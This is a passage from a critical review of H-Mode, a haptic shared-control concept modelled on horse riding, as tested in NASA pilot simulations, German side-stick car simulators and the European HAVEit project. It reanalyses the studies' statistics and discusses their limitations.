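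A later test by the DLR group gives a rough idea of the difference. In *Balancierte Gestaltung kooperativer multimodaler Bedienkonzepte für Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Kelsch, Heesen and colleagues, 2009), six people drove a simulated car whose steering wheel gave a double tick to suggest changing lanes. On first contact, while busy with secondary tasks, they recognised the signal and understood it correctly in only 5 of 12 situations. None of them found it annoying. Some did not consistently notice a force on the accelerator pedal that increased with the danger. Such a push should be among the easiest signals to interpret, but drivers cannot benefit from that if they don't notice it. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, and the signals came through a wheel and a pedal rather than a stick.

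The one-dimensional study examined expectations and usability, so its results are not direct evidence about safety. Choosing the wrong gap in the simulation could not hurt anyone, and people may push less boldly against a real vehicle on real ice. To find out whether the signals prevent collisions, researchers would have to compare drivers with and without them in dangerous situations, including some in which the automation was wrong. They would also have to restore steering, so that the stick carried sideways forces as well as forward and backward ones. A driver signaled to slow down and move left would then have to feel both signals in one push.

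## The aircraft version and its test with 24 pilots

An aircraft can climb and descend as well as turn and change speed, so its pilot has to communicate more to the automation than the driver in the one-dimensional study. NASA Langley first simulated a vehicle moving in two dimensions, and then a light aircraft near a small airport. Goodrich and colleagues described the aircraft version in 2006 and expected it to suit single-pilot and remotely flown aircraft.

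The H-mode's designers wanted an alternative to the controls of a modern airliner. In those aircraft, the pilot can move the stick and throttle, turn knobs on an autopilot panel to set a heading or altitude, or type the names of places into a flight management system, a computer that flies a stored route. All three can control parts of the flight at once. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, compared them to three languages, each with its own input device. A typed name also doesn't show where the place is. The crew of American Airlines Flight 965, which crashed near Cali in Colombia, had entered a waypoint (a named point on the map) unrelated to their intended route. A pilot who has to point the aircraft at a place before the automation will fly there should be less likely to make that mistake.

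### From the stick to the wings

The lowest layer of the system, the inner loop, is a fly-by-wire autopilot that runs all the time. In a conventional light aircraft, the pilot has to coordinate several control surfaces and the engine to fly a steady turn. With the inner loop, the pilot uses the stick to indicate where the aircraft should go, and software works out how to move the surfaces. The software also keeps the aircraft within safe limits, for example by preventing it from flying too slowly for the wings to support it. Goodrich and colleagues compared this layer to a horse's spinal cord and hindbrain, which coordinate the legs so that a rider can ask for a trot without placing each hoof.

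This layer may account for much of the system's ease of use. *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* (Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, 2011) cites a 1994 simulator study by Stewart in which seven novices used similarly simplified controls and a display of the path to follow. All seven took off, flew a circuit and landed on their first attempt, without training. They had no horse-like automation, so a later finding that people can easily fly with H-Mode would not show that such automation was the reason.

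It also makes the pilot dependent on the automation. After certain failures, fly-by-wire airliners of the time could revert to a state in which the pilot essentially flew the bare aircraft. That would be unacceptable for someone who had learned only the simplified controls. It would also be a severe version of Bainbridge's problem, since the operator would need a skill he had never had. The 2011 paper calls building a certifiable system that avoids this a major technical challenge.

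The horse-inspired automation sits above the inner loop. It combines data from sensors and other aircraft with stored maps of terrain and airways to assess the situation. On loose rein, it generates and follows a path. On tight rein, NASA's version generated no path and did not act on the stick unless it detected an imminent conflict. DLR was investigating a gentler alternative for tight rein, in which the operator would continuously feel guidance toward the automation's preferred path. This gives more warning of what the automation might do, but the operator must distinguish routine guidance from a sign of danger.

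Both organisations were trying potential-field guidance for avoiding obstacles. The automation adds a push away from each obstacle to the path-following command, and the push grows as the aircraft approaches. For example, a storm just to the left of the route bends the route to the right. Goodrich and colleagues found this method intuitive and predictable, but pushes from several obstacles can partly cancel each other. The team was experimenting with simple extra rules for such cases.

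The automation sends its commands to the inner loop by moving the active stick. In the 2011 version, the position of the stick (and of the power lever, which works in the same way) was the only connection between the two layers. The automation therefore could not turn the aircraft without moving the stick under the pilot's hand. If the stick behaves like a simple spring, its displacement is

*x* = (*F*<sub>pilot</sub> + *F*<sub>automation</sub>) / *k*

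where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and the two forces have opposite signs when they oppose each other. Suppose the automation pushes left with 6 newtons to avoid traffic, and the pilot pushes right with 10. The stick moves as if someone had pushed it right with 4 newtons, so the aircraft turns right, but less sharply than the pilot intended, and he can feel why. Limiting the automation's force ensures that he can always overpower it. Goodrich and colleagues also suggested reducing the resistance once the pilot had shown an "unambiguous and informed" intent to continue. Software can measure how hard and how long he pushes, but it has no direct way to tell whether he is informed.

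An interaction manager interprets each push on the stick. On tight rein, a light push is ordinary steering. On loose rein, it fine-tunes the automation's target, which during an automatic landing is the aircraft's aim point on the runway. The stick feels heavier as the target approaches the limit of what the automation will accept. A firm, sustained push returns the aircraft to tight rein. An arbitration function within the interaction manager controls these transitions, using a few discrete signals, including "yes", "no", a stronger "NO" and "I am unsure". In 2006 the team was still comparing touch signals with dedicated buttons as ways for the pilot to send these signals.

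### Entering a holding pattern

A holding pattern shows how these parts work together. It is a racetrack-shaped course that an aircraft flies around a fixed point (a "fix"), usually while waiting to land. With H-Mode, the pilot starts by steering towards the fix on tight rein, rather than selecting it by name as he would with a conventional flight management system.

The main display shows the fix as a transparent vertical pole, and the flight path marker shows where the aircraft is heading. The pilot steers until the marker rests steadily on the pole. The point where the marker touches the pole also sets the altitude, which the automation rounds to a suitable value. If the marker meets the pole at 3,080 feet, for example, the automation might choose 3,000. The pole covers only altitudes that suit the procedure, so the pilot cannot easily select an unsuitable one.

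When the marker settles, the automation highlights the holding pattern to show that it can fly the pattern. The pilot accepts with a "yes" signal. A magenta line then shows the path the automation will follow, and the stick changes its feel to indicate that the automation now has the lead. If several procedures fit the situation, the pilot chooses between them with another signal.

As with the one-dimensional vehicle, the pilot leads and then hands over control, but the aircraft version always shows him what he is accepting. Much of the information is visual, so a pilot looking elsewhere could feel through the stick that the aircraft was turning, but could not choose the right altitude on the pole.

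### Turns and landings that need the pilot

The automation can fly each of these procedures but not a whole preprogrammed route. The pilot can plan a route on a separate device and see it on his displays, but he has to start each major turn and change of altitude himself. Automating the sequence would have been easy, since existing airliners already did it, but Goodrich and colleagues left it out to keep the pilot regularly involved without tiring him. Leaving it out also limits what the pilot and automation have to communicate about, because they don't need to exchange information about events an hour away.

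Schutte and colleagues claimed that the pilot would never need to ask what the aircraft was doing, because he would have just commanded it. This is too strong, since a pilot may forget his last command during a long leg, and the automation can change course to avoid a hazard. But he is less likely to lose track than someone who entered the entire route before take-off.

The drawback is that the pilot has to remember to act. Schutte and colleagues acknowledged this as a possible "Achilles Heel", because people are bad at remembering to do things later, especially when distracted. They had the automation prompt the pilot before each turn and make the prompts more insistent if he did not respond. The pilot therefore relies on the alerts to stay involved, and a failed alert could leave him unaware that he had missed a turn.

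The other important choice in the H-Mode design is that the pilot must make a control input at decision height to confirm that landing is safe. Decision height is the point on an instrument approach at which the pilot must either see enough of the runway to continue or abandon the attempt. If the pilot makes no input, the aircraft starts a missed approach, climbing away instead of landing.

This treats a lack of response as a refusal, whereas conventional automation would carry on. It also shows whether the pilot can still respond. Goodrich and colleagues cited the Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart as an example of how an incapacitated crew can go undetected until the situation is extreme. Climbing away gives the system time, though it does not solve the problem of an unconscious pilot. The 2011 paper proposes that the aircraft should eventually land by itself if the pilot remains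 unresponsive.

After hundreds of routine landings, however, the pilot might confirm out of habit without looking at the runway. If he merely forgets to respond, the missed approach is unnecessary, and he must deal with an unexpected climb close to the ground. To find out whether confirmation improves safety, researchers would need to present trained pilots with an unsafe runway and see whether they still confirmed, which the experiments below did not do.

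### Point and shoot

NASA developed H-Mode for aircraft into the Haptic Flight Control System, part of a cockpit concept called the Naturalistic Flight Deck. Schutte and colleagues described the system as a "point and shoot" interface. The pilot points the aircraft at a displayed path and pulls a trigger on the stick, and the automation joins the path and follows it. If several paths lie ahead, the pilot presses a button to cycle through them before pulling the trigger. If there are none, pulling the trigger makes the automation hold the current track.

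The power lever has a trigger too. The pilot can use it to set an arrival time for a waypoint without typing. He watches the predicted arrival time as he moves the lever, and pulls the trigger when the prediction is right. He can then adjust the target with small pushes on the lever.

A pilot is less likely to pull a trigger by accident than to relax his hand, which was one way to hand over control in the first draft of the touch vocabulary. But pulling a trigger is less like riding a horse. The 2011 design also had buttons for choosing and leaving paths, and a small switch for setting altitude. The pilot could still feel the automation through the stick and press on it to adjust a held track, but he now gave some of his most important commands by pressing buttons. This seems a sensible compromise, although the pilot has to learn the buttons as well as the feel of the stick.

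Turbulence could disrupt a system that relies on aiming by shaking the aircraft off its target or jolting the pilot's hand into giving an unintended command. NASA tested this with five pilots in a simulator with a moving cockpit, under three conditions: motion without turbulence, turbulence without motion, and both together. Turbulence without motion represented a remotely piloted aircraft, which might shake while its operator sat still. According to *Naturalistic Flight Deck*, a set of slides for a NASA review (Schutte, 2012), the pilots performed six tasks typical of flying near an airport, including pointing at a path to join it, choosing between paths at a junction and avoiding a conflict.

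The pilots rated each task on the Cooper-Harper scale, which rates how well an aircraft handles and how hard the pilot has to work, with lower numbers being better. The ratings typically rose slightly in turbulence, but the pilots did not find the extra work objectionable. All five rated learning the system as easy or very easy. Goodrich, Williams and Schutte (2008), in *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System*, concluded that the system remained useful with turbulence and motion. Turbulence of the simulated strength is therefore unlikely to make pointing impractical. The pilots also generally thought that turbulence added less work than it would with conventional automation, but the test included no conventional system for comparison.

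### The comparison with manual flight and full automation

Schutte and colleagues ran the larger experiment to find out whether pilots would accept a system that made them handle the stick regularly, and how it would affect their workload and awareness. They recruited 24 male pilots and trained and tested each for 12 hours over two days. The pilots flew a simplified model of a Dash 8, a twin-propeller airliner, on a desktop simulator with an active side stick. The setting was an invented island with seven airports.

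The pilots planned each route on paper, entered it into a graphical planner by connecting points on a map, and then flew it. During the flight, the researchers asked for changes such as a different runway or a course parallel to the planned one. There were three conditions:

- In manual flight, the pilot steered throughout, while random winds pushed the aircraft off course if he neglected it.
- In the haptic condition, the automation held the aircraft on each straight segment and released control at the end. The pilot steered through the turn and pulled the trigger to engage the automation on the next segment.
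- Under full automation, the aircraft followed the whole route, and the pilot monitored it and entered any changes in the planner.

All three conditions used the same displays, including a tunnel of rings to fly through, and signaled each turn with a vibration in the stick and a sound. As secondary tasks, the pilots watched for dots that appeared briefly in the view ahead and added pairs of two-digit numbers at their own pace. The researchers told them that flying always came first.

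Each pilot flew four runs, so he experienced every condition and repeated one of them. The main results were:

| Measure | Manual | Haptic | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, on a scale with 20 divisions | 16.6 | 12.5 | Not given |
| Effort, on the same scale | 15.6 | 12.5 | Not given |
| Sums answered per minute | 3.4 | 4.3 | Not given |
| Dots identified correctly | 75.5% | 81.4% | Not given |
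| Correct answers to questions about the flight | Not given | 149 of 224 | 138 of 224 |
| Self-rated awareness of progress along the route | Not given | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| Average time to notice the automation failure | Does not apply | 26.4 s | 117.0 s |
| Pilots preferring it for flying alone | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Pilots preferring it for flying with the secondary tasks | 1 | 16 | 7 |

The gaps matter because Schutte and colleagues compared the haptic system with manual flight on workload and secondary tasks, and with full automation on awareness. A system between manual flight and full automation would be expected to do well in these comparisons. The 2011 paper fills part of the gap by reporting no significant difference between the haptic system and full automation in mental workload or effort, although the pilots generally said full automation involved the least work.

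The reduction in mental workload compared with manual flight is convincing. The gap of about four points is large for this scale, and a reduction makes sense because the automation steered between turns. The pilots also did better on the secondary tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant.

The evidence about awareness is weaker. The researchers blanked the screens at intervals and asked questions such as which waypoint came next. Pilots answered about 67% of the flight questions correctly in the haptic condition and 62% under full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They felt more aware of their progress with the haptic system, though they may not have been. That result only just reached significance, and their ratings of how aware they were of position and heading did not differ significantly. Schutte and colleagues suggested that they may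 have asked too few questions to detect a real difference.

Their analysis also treated repeated runs by the same pilots as if different people had flown them. A comparison between two conditions used 64 runs from only 24 pilots. A pilot who tends to give high ratings may do so every time, so the runs are not independent. Treating them as independent can make a difference look more or less certain than it is, depending on how the ratings are related. This error probably doesn't account for the large workload result, but it leaves little confidence in the borderline result about progress.

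The preferences need a similar correction. Schutte and colleagues reported that pilots preferred the haptic system to full automation, by 15 votes to 6, at the 1% significance level. Their calculation treated the two counts as coming from separate groups of 24 pilots, but there was only one group, and each pilot had one vote. Among the 21 who chose one of these two systems for flying alone, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if pilots had no real preference. The haptic system was still clearly the most popular of the three, but its lead over full automation is less certain than they reported.

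### The silent failure

In one of the four runs, the automation failed, switching off without warning. All the pilots noticed, after an average of 26.4 seconds with the haptic system and 117.0 seconds under full automation. This result is the most relevant to the problem of people who only monitor the automation.

Under full automation, the failure left the aircraft in a turn, and it flew in circles until the pilot noticed. In the haptic condition, the pilot was already steering through the turn, and he discovered the failure when he tried to engage the automation on the next segment and it did not respond.

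This is an advantage of the design, because regular handovers also work as regular checks. But it does not show that touch kept the pilot better informed while the automation was flying. To test that, the researchers would have had to switch the automation off in the middle of a segment, when the pilot might be adding numbers with no reason to touch the stick.

The sample was also small. The published statistics imply 16 failure runs, eight in each condition. The haptic times were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 7.4 seconds, but under full automation it was 116.8 seconds, about as large as the average. At least one pilot must have taken more than three and a half minutes, so a few slow responses could account for much of the difference. The published test just reached the usual 5% threshold, but it assumes a similar spread in both groups. Welch's version, which drops that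 assumption, gives a p-value of about 6%. The result is promising but needs repeating with more pilots.

Even a 26-second response would be far too slow on a road, where a car at 75 mph covers nearly 900 metres in that time. An aircraft in cruise usually has more room for a late response, so the researchers who tested automation failures in simulated cars faced a harder problem.

### Who took part, and what remained untested

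The sources conflict on whether the pilots were instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly in cloud by reference to instruments. The study's abstract and the 2011 paper say they were. The study's method section and Schutte's slides say they were not, and that they had between 50 and 300 hours of flying. The method section is probably right, since it gives precise entry requirements. If so, the participants were relatively inexperienced pilots used to steering by hand, which may have made them favour the stick. Airline crews with years of experience using full automation might have chosen differently.

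The simulator also controlled speed automatically in every condition and had no throttle, so the pilots never used the haptic power lever. The runs ended before touchdown. Between segments, the haptic condition was essentially manual flight, without the forces that warn a pilot of hazards on tight rein. The experiment therefore tested the decision to involve the pilot at every turn much more thoroughly than negotiation by touch.

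The experiment also did not test the argument about three languages, because pilots in the full-automation condition used the same simple graphical planner as everyone else, with no autopilot knobs or keypad. In February 2012, Schutte planned to address this by comparing the haptic system with a conventional stick, autopilot panel and flight management system, using 12 participants. He planned a further comparison in a more realistic cockpit after that. According to his slides, the team had historically averaged the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, plus one contractor, which may help to explain the slow progress.

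In 2006, Goodrich and colleagues hoped to try H-Mode on a research aircraft if the simulations went well, and suggested a modified Beechcraft Bonanza. Five years later, the team still listed flight testing as necessary, particularly for take-off and landing. They reported no flight in any of their accounts up to 2012. Ali (2016) dates NASA's work on the concept to 2003–2012 in *Automotive-Inspired Inceptors and Control Laws Designed for Simplified Piloted Flight*, a thesis on flying with car-like controls. This suggests the project ended without a flight test, though it does not rule out a later one.

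## Side-stick cars in the Braunschweig and Munich simulators

A car has to follow a lane as well as keep its distance, and its driver has far less time than a pilot to recover when the automation stops. DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems in Braunschweig and the Institute of Ergonomics at the Technical University of Munich worked on H-Mode for cars in a joint project, H-Mode II, funded by the German Research Foundation. In most of this work, the driver used an active side stick to steer, accelerate and brake with one hand.

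DLR already had a prototype that combined steering and speed control, but it had no separate tight-rein and loose-rein modes. *Haptisches Feedback im Spektrum von Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Schieben, Damböck and colleagues, 2008) describes how the two groups added them. The Braunschweig group concentrated on keeping the car in its lane, and the Munich group on controlling its speed.

### How hard the stick pulls

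On both reins, the automation pulls the stick towards the position that would keep the car in its lane and at a suitable speed. On tight rein, the driver feels only a gentle force towards the middle of the lane and a little resistance if she exceeds the speed limit. She can easily overrule both and does most of the driving herself.

On loose rein, the forces are much stronger and supply most of the control input. The driver still has to add some force in bends and when she wants to accelerate. This resembles the production lane-keeping system that left drivers to supply about 20% of the steering force, except that the stick also controls speed. Flemisch and colleagues described the forces only in words such as "slight" and "much stronger", so another laboratory could not reproduce the feel of the stick from their account.

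If the car starts to leave the lane, the system responds with what the DLR group called a "virtual gravel pit", after the gravel beds that slow racing cars when they leave the track. The driver first feels a tick in the stick as information, then a vibration as a warning, and finally a force that steers the car back. In the version Schieben and colleagues described, the sequence began with a small step in resistance, and the final force also slowed the car. They reported that people who did not yet know the design had asked for much the same sequence.

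The corrective forces are stronger on loose rein, but the vibration has the same strength and frequency on both reins. Leaving the road is equally dangerous either way, so the designers saw no reason to vary the warning. This warning is clearer than the "Alive" vibration in the one-dimensional study, which conveyed both the danger and the degree of automation.

The designers used double ticks only on loose rein, for example to help the driver and the automation settle which way to go at a fork. They left double ticks out of tight rein for the time being because the driver's hand was already busy steering.

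### Choosing a speed

The Munich group first asked staff and students what they would expect if their vehicle behaved like a good-natured, trained horse. On tight rein, people expected to keep full control of the speed at all times, so the group made the automation advise the driver without stopping her.

Suppose the legal limit is 100 km/h, but the automation sets a limit of 80 because of rain and poor visibility. Up to 80, the driver feels only the stick's normal spring resistance. At 80, the resistance rises abruptly. She can push through it, but the force increases as she goes further over the limit, and the stick also vibrates if she reaches a speed the automation classifies as dangerous.

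On loose rein, the automation holds a set speed, which the driver can change within a range. If conditions worsen and the set speed is now outside the range, the automation brings it back without being asked. The group had two ideas for how the driver should choose the speed:

- In the first, she drives the car to the speed she wants and the automation adopts it. If she goes past the end of the range, she feels the same step, growing force and vibration as on tight rein.
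- In the second, she gives a tick on the stick to ask for the next speed up or down, much as she would press a button on a cruise control. The automation can also send a tick to suggest a change. The car changes speed only after the two have agreed.

The first idea makes the two reins feel alike, so drivers have less to learn. With the second, a conflict between the driver and the automation can arise before the car does anything, but a brief tick is easy to miss. The Munich group planned to test its speed-control design with 12 participants.

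### The Braunschweig experiment

The DLR group tested its version in a moving-base driving simulator in 2008. Five men and five women, aged 18 to 59, drove along a curvy, 3.5-kilometre two-way road with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Each drove manually, on tight rein, on loose rein and with full automation, in varied order. Under full automation, the car did all the driving and participants could take their hands off the stick.

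The participants drove each condition with and without a visual search task on a monitor to their lower right. Whenever they had time while driving, they had to find a named place among 20 on a map and read out the number beside it. These details come from Schieben and colleagues, who reported interim results for the first eight participants in what appears to be the same experiment.

Participants solved an average of 6.6 search tasks when driving manually and 35.2 under full automation, with tight and loose rein in between. The fully automated car was somewhat slower, which gave people more time on the same stretch of road. However, mean speeds in all four conditions were between 32 and 41 km/h, so the extra time could explain an increase of at most 28%, while the actual increase was about fivefold. At those speeds, participants solved roughly one task every 50 seconds when driving manually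 and one every 10 seconds under full automation, when they can hardly have been watching the road much.

Participants rated their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In the interim results, their ratings of mental demand while also doing the search task averaged 14.4 for manual driving, 14.3 for tight rein and 9.3 for loose rein. Ratings of effort fell more steadily, from 13.7 to 12.2 and then 9.7. Most of the relief came from loose rein. Tight rein seems to have made driving a little less effortful without freeing much attention, which is consistent with its purpose of keeping the driver in charge.

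The car also kept its lane more precisely as the automation did more, as expected when a motor pulls it towards the middle. On a seven-point scale, the first eight participants rated loose rein 5.5 for usefulness and tight rein 4.5. They rated both as easy to learn. They evidently noticed the difference in control that the designers intended, since on a ten-step scale of who had been in control they placed loose rein towards the car, at 6.6, and tight rein towards themselves, at 4.1.

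The comparison with manual driving probably overstates the benefit of the automation. In the manual condition, participants drove with a side stick and no assistance. They had a day of training with the stick but had presumably driven with a wheel for years, so some of the benefit may have been relief from an unfamiliar control. A fifth condition, with an ordinary wheel and pedals, would have shown how much.

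The phrase "loose rein" may suggest more freedom than the car can safely allow. Before driving the prototype, participants said that on tight rein they would be able to turn to other tasks only briefly, as in an ordinary car. On loose rein, they expected to be able to telephone, operate the navigation system or even work on a laptop. Laptop work is hard to reconcile with a car that needs some of the driver's force in every bend.

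### Ten drivers and a failure in a bend

At the end of each participant's last run, the automation failed in a bend and a warning sounded. The five people driving on loose rein all took over and stayed on the road, though some drove briefly in the opposite lane. The five under full automation all left the road.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with such small groups. If five of the ten drivers would have left the road in either condition, the probability of all five being in the fully automated group would have been 1 in 252. But five loose-rein drivers are too few to estimate reliably how often such drivers would recover. Even if 45% of them would normally leave the road in such a bend, all the drivers in a group of five would stay on it about one time in 20.

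It is also unclear what made the difference. Drivers in the fully automated mode may have had their hands off the stick, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres during each second spent reaching for it. The loose-rein drivers were already holding the stick. They had also been adding force in every bend, so when the automation failed they only had to push harder. As in NASA's failure test with pilots, the automation stopped when the person was already steering by design.

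This supports the idea behind H-Mode, because loose rein is meant to keep the driver's hand on the stick and give it something to do. But it doesn't show that the loose-rein drivers understood the situation better. To test that, researchers could add a group who rest a hand on the stick under full automation without having to push. They could also make loose rein fail at the end of a straight, just before a bend, when the driver hasn't needed to push for a while and may be looking at the map. Flemisch and colleagues do not say whether the search task was running when the automation failed.

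The test was easier than a real failure in two ways. The warning told the drivers that something was wrong, whereas the NASA pilots had to notice for themselves. The simulated road also had no other traffic, according to Schieben and colleagues. A driver who swerved into the opposite lane and came back counted as having recovered, but on a real road might have hit an oncoming car.

Frustration was low overall but peaked with loose rein, and Flemisch and colleagues traced the peak to one participant's problems with the automation's authority. Strong forces that one driver finds helpful may feel to another like a struggle for the stick. Ten participants are too few to estimate how common this problem is, but it would matter a great deal in a car sold to the public.

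The participants also rated full automation highly, but they did so before it failed. Flemisch and colleagues noted that acceptance after a failure would need separate study. They called all their data preliminary because they had not yet done a thorough statistical analysis. They suggested that loose rein might offer a better balance than full automation between reducing workload and keeping drivers able to take over.

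### Why a stick rather than a wheel

Daniel Damböck and Martin Kienle, who worked on the Munich side of the project, argued in their institute's magazine, Ergonomie aktuell (2008), that the usual controls of a car are a legacy of its mechanics. The steering wheel has its shape because drivers had to turn the front wheels through a steering gear. The accelerator pedal comes from a cable that opened the throttle, and the brake pedal from the need to build up hydraulic pressure. A car moves in only two dimensions, yet its driver uses a wheel, two or three pedals and often a gear lever. In their view, this is why people have to learn to drive and can't simply work it out.

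Drive-by-wire lets designers choose a control to suit the driver. A single stick that moves in two directions corresponds directly to what the car does. It also suits communication by touch better than pedals do. An accelerator pedal can press back to signal that the driver should accelerate less, but it cannot signal braking, because the brake is a separate pedal and the driver's foot is not on it. A stick can push back through its central position and into braking, so one continuous movement can signal anything from easing off to stopping.

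An experienced driver can feel through an ordinary steering wheel how slippery the road is, because the wheel turns more easily when the tyres have less grip. Without a mechanical link, a passive electronic stick cannot convey this, but an active one can simulate it with its motors. Damböck and Kienle also pointed out that touch is better at conveying what to do than why. They suggested using the stick to prompt the action and a sound or display to explain it. This would help the driver in the earlier example, who feels the automation pull back but cannot tell that it has detected ice.

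There are two main ways to connect an active stick to the car, and they differ in which physical quantity carries the command:

| Type of stick | The driver's command | What the driver feels in return |
|---|---|---|
| Force-reflecting | How far she moves the stick | A force that depends on what the car is doing |
| Position-reflecting | How hard she pushes the stick | The position of the stick, which shows what the car is doing |

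With a force-reflecting stick, the driver requests a certain amount of steering by moving the stick a certain distance to the left, and feels the car's response through the stick's resistance. With a position-reflecting stick, the driver pushes forwards to accelerate, and the stick moves forwards only as the car gains speed.

Schieben and colleagues saw an advantage in position reflection because it resembles handling an ordinary object, such as pushing a box, where force is the cause and movement is the result. They cited Bolte's 1991 finding that an active control of this type kept a vehicle on its course significantly more stably than a conventional wheel, which relies mainly on vision. Drivers responded after only about half the delay, because people react faster to touch than to what they see. The comparison changed both the control and the information it gave the driver, so the stick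 itself may account for only part of the improvement. An active steering wheel can also provide information through touch.

*Vehicle steering by side stick*, a Dutch study with a steer-by-wire test vehicle, identified seven parameters that describe how an active stick feels to steer with. The experimenters varied three of them to see how they affected driving performance and workload. Good or disappointing results with one stick may therefore reflect its settings.

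### What the Munich studies found

Kienle, Damböck and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an H-Mode for highly automated vehicles*, compared a wheel and pedals with several configurations of an active side stick. They concluded that two-dimensional controls have the potential to combine communication between driver and automation with "acceptable drivability". They wanted a control that drivers could handle well enough and that would carry touch signals in both directions, and did not claim that people drive better with a stick.

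Modest conclusions seem right, because a stick is at a disadvantage with anyone who can already drive. *Evaluation Of Active Sidesticks As Alternative Controls In Real Traffic*, a separate comparison from Aachen, notes that drivers are trained on steering wheels and used to them, but still describes substantial potential advantages of side sticks, as in aviation. A fair test would have to give people enough practice with the stick to offset years with a wheel, and include emergencies, in which drivers may fall back on old habits.

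In a later experiment by the Munich group, haptic assistance significantly improved driving with an active side stick, and participants' ratings suggested that it also reduced their workload. This is stronger evidence for the benefits of the assistance than for those of the stick, since all the participants used a stick.

The same experiment examined whether the car's own accelerations and vibrations affect stick driving. A sideways lurch can move the driver's arm and cause an unintended steering command. The group found no verifiable effect on performance, and the participants did not notice one. NASA had reached a similar conclusion about turbulence with its pilots. However, a simulator can reproduce only some of a real car's motion, and failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing that any effect must be small.

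The Munich group also worked on changing between levels of automation by measuring how hard the driver grips the control. This implements the firm-grip signal from the 2003 proposal, but a startled driver could trigger it by accident.

The two groups planned to take each design from the theatre technique to fixed and moving simulators and then to a real vehicle. DLR had a test car, the FASCar, that a driver could steer with a side stick. All the results above come from simulators, except those from the separate work in the Netherlands and Aachen.

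### Adding a function for approaching slower vehicles

The prototype in the 2008 experiment could hold a lane and a speed, but it was driven on a road with no other cars. The DLR group then added a function for approaching a vehicle ahead, with actions ranging from suggesting a lane change to emergency braking and swerving. *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern* (Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues, 2010) describes the design and its first test. The researchers used an active steering wheel and active pedals, which shows that H-Mode does not depend on a side stick.

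The function measures urgency by time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. A car travelling 10 metres per second faster than a lorry 50 metres ahead has a time to collision of five seconds. The designers based the boundaries between stages mostly on human behaviour. The low stage starts at about the point where drivers on average decide to change lanes. The medium stage starts while a distracted driver still has time to react, and the high stage starts while an attentive driver still has time. At the maximum stage, only the automation can respond quickly enough.

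| Urgency | Tight rein | Loose rein |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No signal | If the next lane is free, a double tick in the wheel suggests moving into it |
| Medium | The accelerator pedal pushes back with growing force | The same, starting one second earlier |
| High | A double tick in the pedal, then a growing vibration | The same, and the car brakes partially |
| Maximum | Full automatic braking, or a swerve if it is too late to brake and there is room | The same |

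Signals start earlier on loose rein because the driver is less involved and may need time to get back into the task. The later signals are alike on loose and tight rein, since a collision two seconds away is equally urgent on both. If a vehicle appears suddenly, the function skips the earlier stages. The driver can resolve the situation at any time before the last stage by braking or changing lanes. During the emergency manoeuvre, the prototype disconnected the driver's controls so that she could not interfere. The designers acknowledged that this depends on very reliable sensors, because a false detection could make the car swerve and the driver could not correct it.

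Heesen and colleagues first asked the six test participants what they would expect from a vehicle modelled on a horse, and from two alternatives, an "electronic co-pilot" and a "co-system". Participants more strongly expected the horse-like vehicle to feel what the operator was doing, to let the operator feel its intentions and to have a will of its own. Their answers about it also varied less, which may mean that the horse gives people a more definite picture. This somewhat weakens the objection that few drivers have ever ridden a horse, though almost any animal would have given a more definite picture than a term as abstract as "co-system".

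The researchers then used the theatre technique in reverse. The participants played the automation, moving the wheel and pedals as they thought the car should, while a team member felt these movements through a second, linked set of controls. Nearly all demonstrated or described a sequence that began with information and ended in automatic action, as in the prototype. But five of the six expected a car on loose rein to change lanes by itself at low or nearly medium urgency, a decision the designers had left to the driver to keep her involved. The earlier participants who thought of working on a laptop had also expected loose rein to do more for them than its designers intended.

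The participants then drove in the middle lane of a simulated three-lane motorway while doing a visual task. This was apparently the same trial in which Kelsch and colleagues reported that drivers often missed or misunderstood the double tick in the wheel. Heesen and colleagues suspected that most drivers overlooked the accelerator pedal's push at medium urgency because the force began too gently and grew too slowly, so their feet adapted to it. All the drivers noticed the pedal's double tick and vibration at high urgency and recognised them as insistent. A sudden pedal signal therefore worked much better than a gradual one, which is awkward for a concept that emphasises continuous communication by touch.

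The participants liked the function overall and tended to prefer loose rein. They thought it made the car more controllable, particularly in critical situations, and rated its timing about right. However, many had reacted before the early signals began, so nobody could judge the tight-rein version at low urgency, and several other ratings came from only a few people.

Participants rated the function as slightly less helpful for controllability in critical situations after the researchers explained how it worked. Heesen and colleagues suggested that many participants had believed on the first run that they were carrying out the emergency manoeuvres themselves, and realised only after the training that the automation had taken over and briefly removed their control. If this explanation is right, drivers can misjudge whether they or the automation are in control, even with their hands on the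 wheel and a foot on the pedal.

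## The European HAVEit project and its levels of automation

HAVEit, short for Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport, was a research project in which European vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes built cars and trucks with several levels of automation. The supplier Continental led it from January 2008 to July 2011. In *The HAVEit project*, Schieben (2012) reports 17 partners and a budget of €28 million, including €17 million from the EU. Volkswagen and Volvo took part, as did DLR, where Flemisch and Anna Schieben were also working on H-Mode.

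*Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport*, the project page of the Greek partner ICCS, lists three aims: to work out how driver and automation should divide the driving task, to design vehicle electronics that tolerate failures, and to develop more capable assistance functions. DLR and four other institutes in Germany, France and Greece built a prototype, called the "Joint System", for the division of tasks. Manufacturers were then to apply its principles to vehicles closer to production.

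### What HAVEit took from H-Mode

H-Mode's influence on HAVEit is clearest in the touch signals. Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Highly Automated Driving*, describe a steering wheel and accelerator pedal with motors that let the driver feel what the automation is doing. The motors give continuous feedback about the car's path, a vibration for danger, and ticks or double ticks for individual manoeuvres. They state that they derived this mix of signals from the H-Mode project.

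The two projects also shared methods. HAVEit arranged its levels on DLR's automation spectrum and used the theatre technique. For one of HAVEit's planning methods, Flemisch and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Löper and Flemisch on manoeuvre-based automation in both projects. This suggests that the projects developed the method together, but not that HAVEit inherited it from H-Mode.

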